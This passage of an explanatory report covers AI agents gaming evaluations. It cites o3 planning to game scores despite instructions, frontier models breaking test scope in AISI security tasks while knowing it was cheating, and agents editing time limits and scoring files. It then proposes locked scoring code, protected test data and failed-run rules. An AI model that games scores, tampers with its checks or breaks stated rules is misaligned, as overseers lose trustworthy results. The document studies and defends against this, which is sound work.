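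On one task, METR found that telling o3 to solve the problem as intended, or not to cheat, made almost no difference, and the model still planned to game the score in most runs. It did so in 14 of 20 runs even when the prompt presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences. With only 20 runs per prompt, the true rate in that condition could be anywhere from about 48% to 85%, so METR could have missed a moderate effect. Misunderstanding is a poor explanation for o3's behavior, because when METR asked it ten times whether one such plan it had proposed followed the user's intention, it answered "no" every time.

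More recent models also break stated rules. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, examines security tests in which models had to break into simulated systems within a defined scope. Every model examined sometimes tried to go outside that scope or do something the rules prohibited. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. In some runs, the model considered in its reasoning whether an action would be cheating, then went ahead. This is the clearest evidence that agents sometimes pursue a score by breaking a rule they know about. However, these were hacking tasks, and a model might be more inclined to look for ways round the rules in them than in a study of sleep.

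Asking the agent afterwards is much less informative. The models in AISI's tests described their cheating as wrong less than half of the time and often said it was allowed, which could be a real misunderstanding or an excuse. Their reasoning often did not mention the action, but this omission does not show what they knew.

Rerunning the task with one change would be a better test. Researchers could put a time limit in The AI Scientist's experiment script, then run it 100 times unchanged and 100 times with a comment that the limit is fixed. If the share of runs with an extended limit fell from 30% to 10%, the missing rule would explain most of the edits. In a further 100 runs, the harness could stop the experiment on time regardless of the limit in the script, and the instructions could explain this. An agent that understood the task would then have no reason to edit the limit, so any remaining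 edits would point to confusion. These runs could not prove what happened in 2024, because the model and the instructions may have been different.

### Rules, locks and failed runs

The institute should state each limit as a rule and tell the agent what to do if it can't meet it. For example, the instructions could read: "The analysis must finish within two hours. If it cannot, report how far you got. You may not change this limit." The second sentence gives the agent an acceptable way to stop. Hamin and Edelman also recommend clear rules, along with closing loopholes and reviewing the logs. The results for o3 suggest that a rule alone will not stop every agent. But a rule removes one of the three explanations, so if an agent changes the limit anyway, the institute will know that a missing instruction was not the reason.

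The agent should not be able to edit the program that calculates its score and enforces its limits, as Lenat decided for Eurisko. When Atinafu and Cohen calculated scores with a clean copy outside the agents' workspace, no attempt at tampering succeeded. Runs took about 25 to 31% longer, but only about 2% longer when the agent made no edits. The test data needed separate protection, because in scripted attacks a model could still train on the test answers when only the scoring program was locked. Locking only the answers still allowed tampering with the score, and both attacks failed only when the program and the answers were both locked.

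These protections should be in place from the first run. In two of the self-improving systems that Wang and colleagues audited, suspect changes from the first ten iterations were still in the final agent after 80 to 100. Such changes are hard to find later, even with an AI system's help. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) built a test called HackBench and found that current research agents were not good enough at locating hacks.

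Locking the evaluation code does not fix flaws already in it, such as the one the AI CUDA Engineer exploited. A research agent that designs its own evaluation can also make it easy to pass without changing anyone else's files. Huang and colleagues therefore recommend recalculating results independently, on data chosen to expose likely exploits. For the health dataset, the institute could run the agent's analysis program on records with the outcome column shuffled. If the program still reported a strong link between sleep and weight, it would be faulty.

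If a limit or a scoring file has changed despite these precautions, the run should count as failed. The harness can detect the change by comparing each protected file with a clean copy before it accepts a result. Nobody has to establish the agent's motive first. NIST points out that a measurement's validity depends on whether the solution went against the evaluator's intent, which can happen even if the model broke no explicit rule. A laboratory might use a similar pass-fail rule for fabrication, but this one is easier to apply because a program can compare two files without a judge.

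The rule will sometimes reject good work. It would have rejected Gemini's correct solution because of an edit that gave Gemini no advantage. The institute could keep the files and rerun the same solution under the original limits, which would recover the good result without accepting the altered run.

METR warns that punishing a model during training whenever a monitor catches it gaming the score may teach it to do so in ways the monitor misses. METR suggests fixing the loophole in the scoring program instead. A developer could follow this advice by leaving flagged runs out of the training data and closing the loophole before the next round.
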